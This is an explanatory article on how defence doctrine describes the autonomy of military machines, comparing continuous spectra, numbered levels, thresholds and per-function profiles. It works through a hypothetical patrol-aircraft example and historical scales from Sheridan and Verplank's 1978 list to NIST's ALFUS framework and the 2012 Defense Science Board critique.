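# Autonomy in Defence Doctrine: A Continuous Range of Decision Authority or Discrete Levels

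## What it means to delegate a decision to a military machine

In military usage, autonomy is a machine's freedom to decide and act without a person's prior approval. Machines have had some of that freedom for a long time. A mine goes off when a ship or vehicle triggers it, and a missile-defence battery can fire at an incoming rocket sooner than its crew could. Anyone who buys, tests, commands or regulates such a machine has to put in writing how much it may decide alone, in contracts, test plans, legal reviews and doctrine, the published principles that guide how a force fights.

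Writers on defence disagree about how to describe the authority delegated to a machine. Some treat autonomy as a continuous range from full human control to wide delegation. Some divide that range into numbered levels. Others draw a single line, usually at weapons that select their own targets, and attach legal duties or senior reviews to everything beyond it. These writers disagree partly about what autonomy is, but more about what the description is for. A phrase broad enough for doctrine may be too vague for an engineer to use, and a lawyer may be unable to apply the numbered level that an engineer prefers.

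### Permission and ability

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that autonomy results from the "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action" within specific boundaries. By that definition, a commander grants autonomy to a machine. The commander may authorise the machine to do far less than it can, or carelessly authorise it to do more than it does well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents, distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, which is how well it performs on tests. It also reports that most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability tests.

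Defence writers also shift between treating autonomy as delegation and treating it as ability. The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as delegation, then immediately reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can compose and choose among courses of action, which is a test of ability. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses both meanings in one sentence, where autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to the machine and also that the machine is "capable of independent operation without external control".

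Permission is the more useful idea for most of what follows, because armed forces already have a detailed vocabulary for it. Joey Gagnard, in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. Gagnard gives two sample orders. One is to watch a defined area and identify the enemy there. The other, for a high-intensity war with no civilians present, is to identify and destroy targets in the area. The same aircraft might receive either order, but the range of decisions it may make without asking would differ. "Bandwidth" is a convenient word for the width of that range, though Gagnard uses it only for the mental capacity of human operators.

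What a machine is allowed to do can also depend on the task. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, would let a software agent query and consolidate routine logistics data fairly freely. In tactical use, the agent would be limited to alerts and suggestions, and people would directly control any effect on a weapon.

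Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for the result. Many Western forces practise mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out the means. A machine can seem like one more subordinate, and Mark McCallum accepted that comparison in a 2019 article for The Forge, an Australian defence site. Commanders trust human subordinates because of recruiting standards, training and regular testing. Machines that learn would need something equivalent, and McCallum thought that defence organisations would have to create new functions and authorities to provide it.

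### Automatic, automated, autonomous

The words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" mostly describe how complicated a machine's behaviour is. In *Autonomous Systems*, a volume that NATO's transformation command published in 2015, Scharre wrote that people tend to use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, such as those of a tripwire or a toaster, and "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody could predict their behaviour directly by inspecting the code. Scharre found no clear boundaries between the classes. Williams also discussed the terms in a chapter on definitions in the same volume.

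The British Ministry of Defence's 2012 definitions, which Williams reproduces, use predictability to distinguish automated from autonomous systems. Anyone who knows the rules of an automated system can predict its output. An autonomous aircraft's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. The Australian Army has used a slightly different set of three terms: automatic, autonomic and autonomous. "Autonomic" usually refers to a system that regulates its own internal state. The Cove's *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain* describes the three terms as difficult to specify clearly.

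Williams called the difference between automatic and autonomous "almost irrelevant" to how much control a person has, and the example of mines supports his view. A mine is about as simple as a weapon can be, yet once someone has armed it, no person decides whom it kills. Scharre made the point by comparing the mine to a toaster, which also runs on a simple switch with no human involvement but is not dangerous.

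### A patrol aircraft with four functions

Suppose a navy flies an uncrewed patrol aircraft over a busy strait to look for boats laying mines. The aircraft carries a radar, a camera and two small missiles. It has four functions, or separate tasks, and its commander has delegated them to different degrees.

| Function | What the aircraft may do unasked | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | Choose and change its route inside a fixed patrol area | Sets the area before take-off and cannot alter the route in flight |
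| Sensor control | Point the radar and camera at whichever boats it picks | Watches the picture and can redirect the sensors |
| Target nomination | Classify a boat and propose it as a target | Accepts or rejects each proposal |
| Weapon release | Nothing | Decides on each shot and gives the order |

Suppose an aircraft's software can choose a boat and launch a missile at it without human input, but the commander has locked this feature. Unlocking it would immediately give the aircraft more authority without making its software more capable.

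Real weapons can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divided a weapon system into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate, but their targeting is not autonomous. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but its trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous.

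### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often break a decision into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised this scheme, which is usually called the OODA loop. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* follows US Marine Corps doctrine, in which the loop "describes the basic sequence of the command and control process". For the patrol aircraft, a cycle might begin when the radar picks up a boat (observe). The software compares the boat's shape and track with stored patterns and finds a likely minelayer (orient), selects it for nomination (decide) and sends the proposal to the operator (act). The operator's answer and the boat's next move then start another cycle.

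Firlej and Taeihagh explain that one way to gauge a machine's autonomy is to ask how much it depends on people as it moves through this loop. That dependence can vary from stage to stage. The patrol aircraft observes and orients with little help, but it depends on people once it reaches the decision to use a weapon.

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a person *in the loop*, the machine waits for approval before each action, as the patrol aircraft does with its nominations. A person *on the loop* watches and can step in, as the operator can with the sensors. With people *out of the loop*, the machine carries on and nobody can intervene in time, as with the aircraft's navigation. The Department of Defense warns its testers that a single system may move among all three during one mission. They have to test the system with and without human involvement, during hand-overs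 between modes, and when a person ought to intervene but fails to.

The loop terms are convenient, but they describe a person's position without indicating whether that person is exercising judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh cite a US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes would exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". In missile defence, as the testers' guidebook acknowledges, the time available may be too short for an operator to respond effectively, and operators may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. An operator who has too little time is formally on the loop but unable to intervene effectively. A writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point objects that US policy requires human judgement but has no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it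 before the machine's action is complete.

### Four ways to describe an amount

The simplest description treats autonomy as continuous, so that a machine can have slightly more or less of it. Massie's *Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016) describes a spectrum from remote control, where the machine has no authority to decide, to operation without human supervision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports general agreement in the literature that autonomy is a spectrum and not a binary property. A spectrum has room for any machine, including those not yet built. But a continuous quantity such as speed has a unit, and writers who call autonomy a spectrum seldom offer one. Without some such measure, nobody can check the claim that the patrol aircraft is "highly autonomous". One possible unit is operator inputs per hour, which could measure the frequency of operator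 interaction that Firlej and Taeihagh list among the things that matter.

An *ordinal* scale ranks items without measuring the distances between them. Numbered autonomy levels are ordinal, from the ten-level scale of 1978 to the five-level table that *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposed for command with AI. Williams pointed out that level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and that the step from 1 to 2 is not comparable with the step from 7 to 8.

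Autonomy levels cannot be meaningfully averaged, because only their order carries meaning. For example, on a five-level scale, aircraft A might have one function at level 1 and another at level 5, while aircraft B has one at level 2 and another at level 3. A averages 3 and B averages 2.5, so A looks more autonomous. Relabelling the five levels 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9 preserves their order, but A now averages 5 and B averages 6.5, which reverses the ranking although neither aircraft has changed.

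A *threshold category* is defined by a single yes-or-no test. The US test for an autonomous weapon is whether the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A threshold determines which rules apply, but it doesn't measure how far a machine is from the line. The test can also be less clear than it seems. The patrol aircraft with locked software is not *permitted* to select and engage targets, but whether it *can* depends on whether the test considers the software alone or the software with its lock in place.

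The last kind is an *autonomy profile*, a list that gives the degree of delegation for each function. The table above is one. A profile preserves differences that a single number loses. With four functions and four possible degrees of delegation for each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different profiles, which a ten-level scale reduces to ten levels. However, profiles are harder to rank. If one aircraft has at least as much delegation as another in every function, and more in some, it has more autonomy overall. If one has more in navigation and the other more in weapon release, they can't be ranked overall until someone decides how much each function counts, which is a judgement about risk.

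These descriptions are compatible. A speed limit is a threshold on a continuous quantity, and each entry in a profile may itself be a level. Defence writers mix the descriptions, sometimes apparently without noticing. In a single sentence, INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* combines "a spectrum of autonomous functions" with a call for differentiated levels.

### Who needs the description, and for what

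Doctrine writers have to cover aircraft, ships and software in one text that will stay in force for years, so they value breadth over precision and find the spectrum attractive. Policymakers have a similar reason to avoid numbers. The testers' guidebook notes that specific metrics quickly become outdated as technology advances, and that people start to aim for them or find ways around them.

Commanders need something narrower because they must tell a particular machine what it may do on a given day, where and until when, and they answer for the outcome. They treat the patrol aircraft's profile almost as an order, and they may want to change one line of it when fishing boats crowd the strait. Lawyers ask whether a rule applies. They cannot answer that from a spectrum, so they need a threshold, or at least a description that shows who made which decision.

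Procurement officials have to write requirements that a supplier can meet and a government can enforce. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable. Williams reports that a key reason for creating levels of autonomy was to help defence leaders and system designers track whether programmes had met their goals for more autonomy. But a contract for "a level 4 patrol aircraft" would not specify how often the aircraft may mistake a trawler for a minelayer. Engineers also need that figure, and they need to know when the software must stop and wait for an answer, and what it should do if none comes.

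Testers work from whatever the others have written. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate which tasks the system takes part in, what the machine and human are meant to do together, how they are meant to do it, and what might prevent them. Testers must also measure how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. For the patrol aircraft, that means separate trials of all four functions and at least one more in which the radio link drops while a nomination is awaiting an answer.

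## Numbered scales of autonomy, 1978 to 2012

### Ten levels for work under water

Many of the numbered scales in defence documents draw on *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report completed in 1978 by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Teleoperators are vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. The report covered their sensors, propulsion and programming languages, as well as the performance of human operators. It also ranked, in ten steps, the ways in which an operator and a computer could divide a task. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* traces earlier rankings of this kind back to the end of the 1950s.

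The US Navy paid for the work. A report by its Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing a manipulator arm for a free-swimming submersible, names the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of Sheridan's research at MIT. The NATO chapter by Williams misspells his name as "Sheradin" and wrongly places him at NASA.

Divers in the 1970s were reaching the limits of safe depth. Teleoperators could go deeper, but muddy water obscured their cameras' view, their arms were slow and clumsy compared with human hands, and their operators had to cope with delay and noise on the link. Nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot to do the job. Sheridan's group favoured a middle course called supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over.

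T. L. Brooks, in the same laboratory, was building an arm that worked this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and keyed in a short program to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the force on the arm exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated. If the force stayed low, the nut was free and control returned to the operator. The ten levels put in order the many possible arrangements between steering every movement by hand and giving the computer the whole job.

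The table paraphrases the list as Sheridan restated it in a 1992 book, the version that later writers on autonomy usually cite. The last column matches each level to the loop terms.

| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | In the loop |
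| 4 | Recommends one action | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if the person asks | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it judges a report necessary | Out of the loop |
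| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The levels run in order, but the steps between them change different things. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) pointed out in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes a decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how the machine carries it out. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, so they are the same for the crew of a boat that a machine has fired on. The difference matters a good deal to someone working a mechanical arm, who can't plan the next move without knowing that the arm has dropped a tool, and it also matters to a commander who must answer for what a machine did.

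Level 6 is vague in a different way, because the scale does not specify how long the veto period lasts. A machine that waits two seconds and one that waits ten minutes are both at level 6, although an operator may have no real chance to object in two seconds.

The patrol aircraft over the strait is hard to place on this scale. Its weapon release is at level 1, since a person decides on each shot. Its target nomination is at level 4, or perhaps level 5 if the operator's acceptance triggers an action. Sensor control doesn't fit any level, because the aircraft points its camera without waiting for approval and the operator can redirect it afterwards, and the scale has no entry for a person who can override an action already under way. A single number for the whole aircraft would therefore describe only one of its functions.

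### One scale for each stage of a decision

Two decades later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, dividing a system's work into four classes of function. Information acquisition covers sensing, monitoring and bringing things to a person's attention, which the radar and camera do on the patrol aircraft. Information analysis covers processing and prediction, such as comparing a boat's track with those of known minelayers. Decision and action selection means choosing among options, and action implementation means carrying out the choice.

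Within each class, automation can lie anywhere on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be automated to a different degree in each. The model combines a continuum with discrete levels, which defence writers often treat as opposing ideas, because a designer can mark levels along each of the four ranges.

Rating the four stages separately shows differences in automation that a single scale hides. Suppose the patrol aircraft's software tracks 200 boats, discards 199 and shows the operator the last one with a recommendation to nominate it as a target. The operator can reject that boat but cannot reconsider the other 199. On the ten-level scale this is level 4, and the person still makes the decision. In the four-stage model, acquisition and analysis are heavily automated, and selection much less so.

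Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can give the operator new coordination work. They recommended that designers judge a proposed level first by its effect on human performance, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions.

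### Levels as goals for military programmes

Armed forces adopted levels largely to check whether their programmes were delivering more autonomy. A programme manager can tell defence leaders that an aircraft has moved from level 2 to level 3, which at least appears to answer that question.

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force developed the best-known scale for uncrewed aircraft, which the Air Force Research Laboratory called the Autonomous Control Levels. It has eleven levels, numbered 0 to 10. Williams reproduces the version that describes each level using the four stages of the OODA loop.

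A remote pilot flies a level 0 aircraft, which has a nose camera and flight sensors. At level 1 the aircraft follows a mission that its crew loaded before take-off, and other traffic has to stay miles away. At level 2 it monitors its own health and can switch to another stored plan or one that the crew transmits. A level 3 aircraft can work out how serious a fault is, compensate for most control failures, and return to base if it is no longer fit for the mission. At level 4 it replans its route on board when something unexpected happens.

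From level 5 upwards, the descriptions include other aircraft. A level 5 aircraft detects its neighbours, avoids collisions and may be able to fly close enough for mid-air refuelling, at least where there is no threat. At level 6 a group optimises its routes together, with aircraft possibly only one to a hundred yards apart. A level 7 aircraft estimates where the enemy is heading, and a level 8 aircraft infers enemy tactics and chooses targets of opportunity. Clough's example of a level 8 order is to go and hunt Scuds, a type of ballistic missile. At level 9 a swarm pursues a strategic goal without supervision, and at level 10 the aircraft is aware of everything in the battlespace and needs little guidance.

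Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks how authority is divided between a person and a computer, while Clough's ranks an aircraft's ability by the difficulty of the situations it can handle. If the patrol aircraft's commander unlocked its missile software, the aircraft would move sharply up Sheridan and Verplank's scale for weapon release but stay at the same level on Clough's, because the software could do no more than before. Clough also included teamwork in the upper levels, so a very capable aircraft that always flies alone is hard to place above the middle of the scale.

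The levels are not ordered by danger either. Williams notes a general assumption that aircraft at lower levels are easier to prove safe, but doubts that an aircraft wholly dependent on a remote pilot can ever be fail-safe. A level 0 aircraft can't fly home if its link to the pilot breaks. Higher up the scale, new abilities bring new hazards. A level 7 aircraft that predicts the movements of friendly and enemy forces could attack a friendly position because the prediction was wrong.

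The US Navy's Office of Naval Research used six levels, and a British defence technology centre took a similar approach. At the lowest level, "human operated", everything the system does results from human input. A "human assisted" system, such as a car's automatic gearbox or anti-skid brakes, works alongside the person and can't act alone. A "human delegated" system, such as automatic flight control, does a limited job once someone switches it on. A "human supervised" system carries out a wide range of activities under general direction, and its supervisor must be able to understand its behaviour easily. Under "mixed initiative", either the person or the system can start an activity. A "fully autonomous" system needs no human intervention in any activity its designers intended, across all the conditions they planned for.

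In 2004 a study group of the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, which gives the alliance the views of defence companies, examined how much autonomy was achievable in safe operations. It defined its own four levels by how flexible the software is. A level 1 system is under remote control, a level 2 system follows fixed built-in reactions, a level 3 system pursues goals by a fixed set of rules, and a level 4 system can modify its rules as it learns, within limits set by rules it may never change. The group placed nearly all the uncrewed aircraft of the time at level 1 or 2.

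| Scale | Steps | Bottom step | Top step | What increases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 to 10 | The person does everything | The computer decides and acts alone | The computer's authority to choose and act |
| Clough | 0 to 10 | A remote pilot flies the aircraft | The aircraft understands the whole battlespace | The difficulty of the situations the aircraft can handle |
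| US Navy | 1 to 6 | All activity begins with a person | No intervention in any intended activity | The system's freedom to start and continue actions |
| NATO industry group | 1 to 4 | Remote control | The system learns and changes its rules | The flexibility of the software |

Because of these differences, a contract for a "level 4" aircraft would require different capabilities depending on the scale used. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the aircraft would recommend an action and wait. On Clough's, it would replan its own route after a fault. On the Navy's, it would work under a supervisor, and on the NATO industry group's, it would rewrite some of its own rules.

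The two scales rate a sea mine differently because the Navy's top level describes independence from people, while the industry group's describes sophistication. Once armed, a mine needs no human intervention to do everything its designers intended, so by the Navy's wording it is fully autonomous, at level 6 of 6. Its reactions are fixed and built in, which puts it at level 2 of 4 on the industry group's scale. Neither group wrote its levels with mines in mind, but both placements are reasonable readings of the text.

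Williams credits single scales with being simple enough for policymakers to understand and for lawyers and regulators to write easily into guidance. The scales are less useful to engineers because the levels are ambiguous, have no basis in measurement and do not refer to particular functions.

### NASA's eight levels for four stages

Unlike the managers of military programmes, who had finished machines to grade, the designers of a spacecraft had to decide how much autonomy to build into it.

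Proud and colleagues worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center on SMART, a prototype flight-management system for the vehicle that would follow the Space Shuttle. They complained that the existing literature addressed the question "Is my system smarter than yours?" when designers needed to know how autonomous a system should be. They surveyed work up to 2002 and found tests for machines that already existed, such as obstacle courses and strategy games, but no standard method for choosing a level of autonomy during design. Much of that work also treated complete autonomy as the goal of every system.

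NASA had reasons to reconsider its reliance on ground control when it planned a new vehicle. Flight controllers on the ground had made most decisions during the Apollo programme because computers were slow and short of memory, and President Kennedy's deadline left no time to improve them. Cost kept the same arrangement in place for the Shuttle. But the new vehicle would sometimes have to launch and dock with nobody aboard, as a rescue craft, and some decisions on which a crew's survival depended would have to be made in a fraction of a second.

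The team had sorted the system's tasks into monitoring, analysing, deciding and acting. They noticed that these resembled the four classes of Parasuraman and colleagues, but they took their terms from Boyd's OODA loop because it also includes feedback and implicit control. Feedback means that a decision can prompt a new observation or analysis and need not lead to an action. Implicit control is a background process that continues unless something interrupts it. On a spacecraft, the guidance and navigation software keeps the craft on its planned trajectory, and SMART would have to complete a whole loop only when something departed from the plan.

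They then wrote eight levels for each of the four stages. The table condenses them.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Computer gathers and filters data, shows nothing | Computer interprets data, shows nothing | Computer ranks options, shows nothing | Computer acts, no human interaction |
| 7 | As level 8, but shows that the program is running | Computer shows results only in set circumstances | Computer shows a short list without reasons | Computer acts, reports only if the context requires it, person can override afterwards |
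| 6 | Computer shows filtered data in order of priority | Computer interprets data and shows all results | Computer shows a short list with reasons | Computer acts and reports, person can override afterwards |
| 5 | Computer shows filtered data without priorities | Computer interprets data, person is the backup | Computer ranks options, shows all results and reasons | Person has a veto period that depends on context |
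| 4 | Computer shows all data and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses and predicts, person interprets | Both rank, computer's ranking takes precedence | Person has a veto period set in advance |
| 3 | Computer shows all data unfiltered, person is the main monitor | Computer leads the analysis with a human backup, person interprets | Both rank, person's ranking takes precedence | Computer acts after approval |
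| 2 | Person gathers data, computer is the backup | Person leads the analysis, computer is the backup | Person ranks, can use the computer as a tool | Person acts, computer is the backup |
| 1 | Person only | Person only | Person only | Person only |

The Observe and Orient columns mostly describe how much raw information still reaches the person. The Decide column covers whose ranking counts and whether the computer gives its reasons. The Act column most resembles the 1978 scale, with approval at level 3 and vetoes at levels 4 and 5. Unlike Sheridan's list, it also includes overriding an action after it has started. The patrol aircraft's sensor control now fits at Act level 6.

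Proud and colleagues tried to make the steps roughly equal in size across the columns, but cautioned that a 5 under Act does not have the same costs or training needs as a 5 under Orient. Their caution is right, and it limits how the numbers can be used, because two functions at level 5 may still differ in price, risk and test plan.

To choose a level for each function, the team wrote a questionnaire for designers, programmers and operators, modelled on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. The first version combined all the answers into one level. The team came to see this as a serious flaw, because it mixed how far people would trust the function with how much autonomy would be worth its cost. For example, if the trust answers gave level 3 and the cost answers gave level 7, the average would be level 5, and a crew that trusted the computer only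 to level 3 might refuse to use the function. Proud and colleagues therefore separated the two kinds of answer.

NASA continued to work on how to choose levels. Jeremy Hart, one of the three engineers, wrote a thesis, *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* (2009), on the Crew Exploration Vehicle, which had to rendezvous and dock automatically.

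A grid like NASA's, which gives each function its own level, can describe many more machines than a single scale can. Clough also divided his levels into the four stages, but he wrote one fixed row for each level, so no row fits an aircraft that observes at level 8 and decides at level 3. Williams lists this kind of mismatch among the unsolved problems of such scales.

*Illustration: counting the profiles.* Suppose a system has four functions, and each can have any of eight levels. There are eight choices for the first function and eight for each of the others, so the number of profiles is 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 8⁴ = 4,096. Williams gives a different rule, the number of ways to choose *d* items from *l* × *d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *l* the number of levels. With four dimensions and eight levels, that means choosing any four boxes from a grid of 32:

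(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960.

The figure of 35,960 is far too high because it includes selections with two boxes in one column. Such a selection could put Observe at both level 2 and level 7 and leave another stage with no level. With two functions and two levels each, for example, there are six ways to choose two boxes from four, but only four are valid profiles, because the other two give both boxes to the same function. Removing the 31,864 impossible selections from the larger grid leaves 4,096, which is still enough to support Williams's point that these scales produce a great many combinations to deal with.

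### ALFUS and the search for a common measure

By the early 2000s, US agencies had several scales and no way to translate between them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, brought together a working group to find a common approach. The group noted in an early draft report that the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Science Board each had its own set of levels. Agencies and companies writing requirements for uncrewed vehicles needed standard definitions that could also serve as measures of performance.

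Huang, Messina and colleagues attributed the difficulty of measuring autonomy to its many dimensions and the many audiences for such measures in *Autonomy Measures for Robots*. In *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang, Messina and Albus set out to build a model that would apply to vehicles with widely different abilities and purposes. The group began by defining its terms. Bruemmer, Ferlis and colleagues, who wrote the volume of terms, came from the Army, Navy and Air Force, the departments of Energy and Transportation, and NIST. Clough was among the contributors.

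The main technical volume, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), contains the models. ALFUS ties autonomy to a machine's ability to achieve its mission goals and uses three axes: mission complexity (how difficult the task is), environmental difficulty (the conditions in which the machine must do it), and human independence (how little the machine relies on people). The group defined human independence as the inverse of human-robot interaction.

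The axes account for context. A vehicle that drives itself along an empty desert track and one that drives itself through a crowded town may be equally independent of people, but the town is a much harder environment. On a scale of human control alone, both vehicles would be at the same level.

The axes aren't fully separate, though. Background slides from NIST list measures of environmental difficulty that include the detail of the map the vehicle must make, its ability to adapt to extreme terrain, climate and obstacles, and its independence from the communications link with its operator. A vehicle that works without a link usually also works without a person's help, so the same feature could raise its score on two axes.

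Williams describes how the scoring works. Analysts break the mission into sub-tasks and, at the lowest level, give each sub-task a score and a weight on each axis. They average the weighted scores, combine the result with the scores at the next level up, and continue until they reach the whole mission. For a single axis, the calculation at each step is a weighted average:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

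where *s* is the score of each sub-task and *w* its weight.

On an invented scale of 0 to 10 for independence from humans, the patrol aircraft might score 8 for navigation, 6 for sensor control, 4 for target nomination and 0 for weapon release. An analyst might group navigation and sensor control as "search", which averages 7 with equal weights, and nomination and release as "engagement", which averages 2. The mission then scores 4.5. Another analyst might reasonably put nomination under search, because classifying boats is part of searching. Search then averages 6, engagement scores 0, and the mission scores 3, although the aircraft, its software and its orders are the same.

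The weights affect the score as much as the grouping does. If an analyst drops the groups and weights the four functions by risk, at 1, 1, 2 and 4, the score is (8 + 6 + 8 + 0) / 8 = 2.75. If the weights reflect time spent in flight instead, at 5, 3, 1 and 1, the score is (40 + 18 + 4 + 0) / 10 = 6.2. A commander worried about an unlawful strike could defend the first set of weights, and a manager trying to reduce the number of operators could defend the second, but they would be using the word autonomy for two different measurements.

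### What an average can conceal

ALFUS has three separate axes, and much of its value is lost when readers combine them. But anyone who wants a single number for a budget line or a progress chart has to combine them.

An average score can hide differences that matter for testing. One aircraft might score 9 for mission complexity, 2 for environmental difficulty and 4 for human independence, while another scores 5 on all three. Both have a mean of 5. The first performs a very complicated mission in easy conditions with a good deal of human help, perhaps a coordinated search over open water with an operator checking every contact. A tester would want to try the first aircraft in much rougher conditions and the second with a much harder mission plan.

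There the calculation is correct but loses information. Averaging ordinal scores has a more serious fault, because renumbering the steps while keeping them in the same order can reverse a ranking, as it did for aircraft A and B on the five-level scale.

Averaging is sound when the scores come from real quantities, such as minutes of operator attention per hour or the number of times a vehicle stops to request help. It is a mistake to turn a verbal judgement such as "needs some supervision" into a 4 and then treat the 4 as a measurement. A scheme with many metrics can contain both kinds of number, and after two or three rounds of averaging nobody can tell which parts of the result were measured and which were judged.

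For weapons, the highest level of delegation in any dangerous function would often be a safer summary than an average. On the invented scores above, the patrol aircraft scores 0 for weapon release until someone unlocks the missiles, after which the score might rise to 10. The maximum would show the whole change. An equally weighted average would rise from 4.5 to 7, and better navigation and sensor software could produce the same increase.

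### What the scales did well

Despite these faults, numbered levels gave engineers, officers and officials a shared way to discuss autonomy. Before 1978, an engineer could call a manipulator "semi-automatic" without making clear who approved what. The ten levels let engineers distinguish a computer that waits for approval from one that gives the operator a limited time to object, a distinction still central to arguments about weapons.

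The vocabulary also spread beyond the laboratories that produced it. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US civil aviation regulator, includes a table of levels of automation from high to low. The chapter also requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode and to warn of failures. The reporting levels at the top of Sheridan's list address the same concern.

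Levels also made rough comparison possible. The NATO industry group placed nearly all uncrewed aircraft at level 1 or 2, which gave governments a useful corrective to talk of autonomous drones, since most of these aircraft were under remote control or following a program. Ranking one aircraft above another requires no arithmetic, so an ordinal scale is adequate, provided both aircraft are rated on the same scale and for the same function.

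The scales worked best as programme goals where each level described something a tester could see. Clough's level 3, for example, can be tested by checking whether an aircraft compensates for a control failure in flight. His upper levels are less helpful because it is hard to design a trial to establish that an aircraft is aware of everything in a battlespace. Numbered goals also encourage managers to treat a higher level as an improvement in itself, an assumption NASA's engineers had objected to. A navy that wants its patrol aircraft to report minelayers reliably may have no use for a higher level of autonomy in weapon release.

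The scales didn't produce the common language that NIST's working group wanted. In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force recommended that the Pentagon give up levels. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, still found no agreed taxonomy or single definition of autonomy, and called the lack of a common language a major impediment to developing autonomous weapons. Some taxonomies focused on how a system takes in information and forms options, and others on what it decides. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unclear Definitions Risk to Success in Fielding Autonomous Aircraft* reports a similar complaint from the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, which urged the Air Force to set common definitions so that the people who write requirements and the engineers who meet them would not misunderstand each other.

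## The Pentagon advisers' case against levels, 2012

The task force that told the Pentagon to give up levels had originally set out to explain why the US armed forces made so little use of the autonomy they already had. In *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, its chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), listed twelve members, including two retired Air Force generals, a retired admiral and David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems. The Defense Science Board (2012) published the full study, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, that July.

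The task force found that the services underused proven software for taking off and landing automatically, planning routes and returning to base after losing contact. It blamed poor design, hurried deployment to recent wars and operators' lack of trust. It also blamed the way people talked about autonomy. The services, and even groups within the same service, were spending a good deal of time and money on competing definitions.

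The Board called autonomy a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a particular action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'". This definition applies autonomy to an action rather than a whole vehicle. The Board also described autonomy as "a continuum from complete human control of all decisions" to delegating many functions under high-level supervision.

That continuum stops short of level 10 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts without regard to the person. The Board held that people supervise every system to some degree, and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. An armed sea mine is hard to reconcile with this claim, because nobody watches over it after the minelayer leaves. The claim covers the mine only if supervision includes the limits its designers built in beforehand, and by that definition almost any system would count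 as supervised.

### Why the Board rejected levels

The Board mainly objected that levels direct attention to the computer and away from the people who work with it. Programme managers had used the scales to set milestones based on the computer functions that each level required. The Board blamed this practice for brittle systems, which perform well in the conditions their designers expected and badly in others. The services then needed extra staff to compensate.

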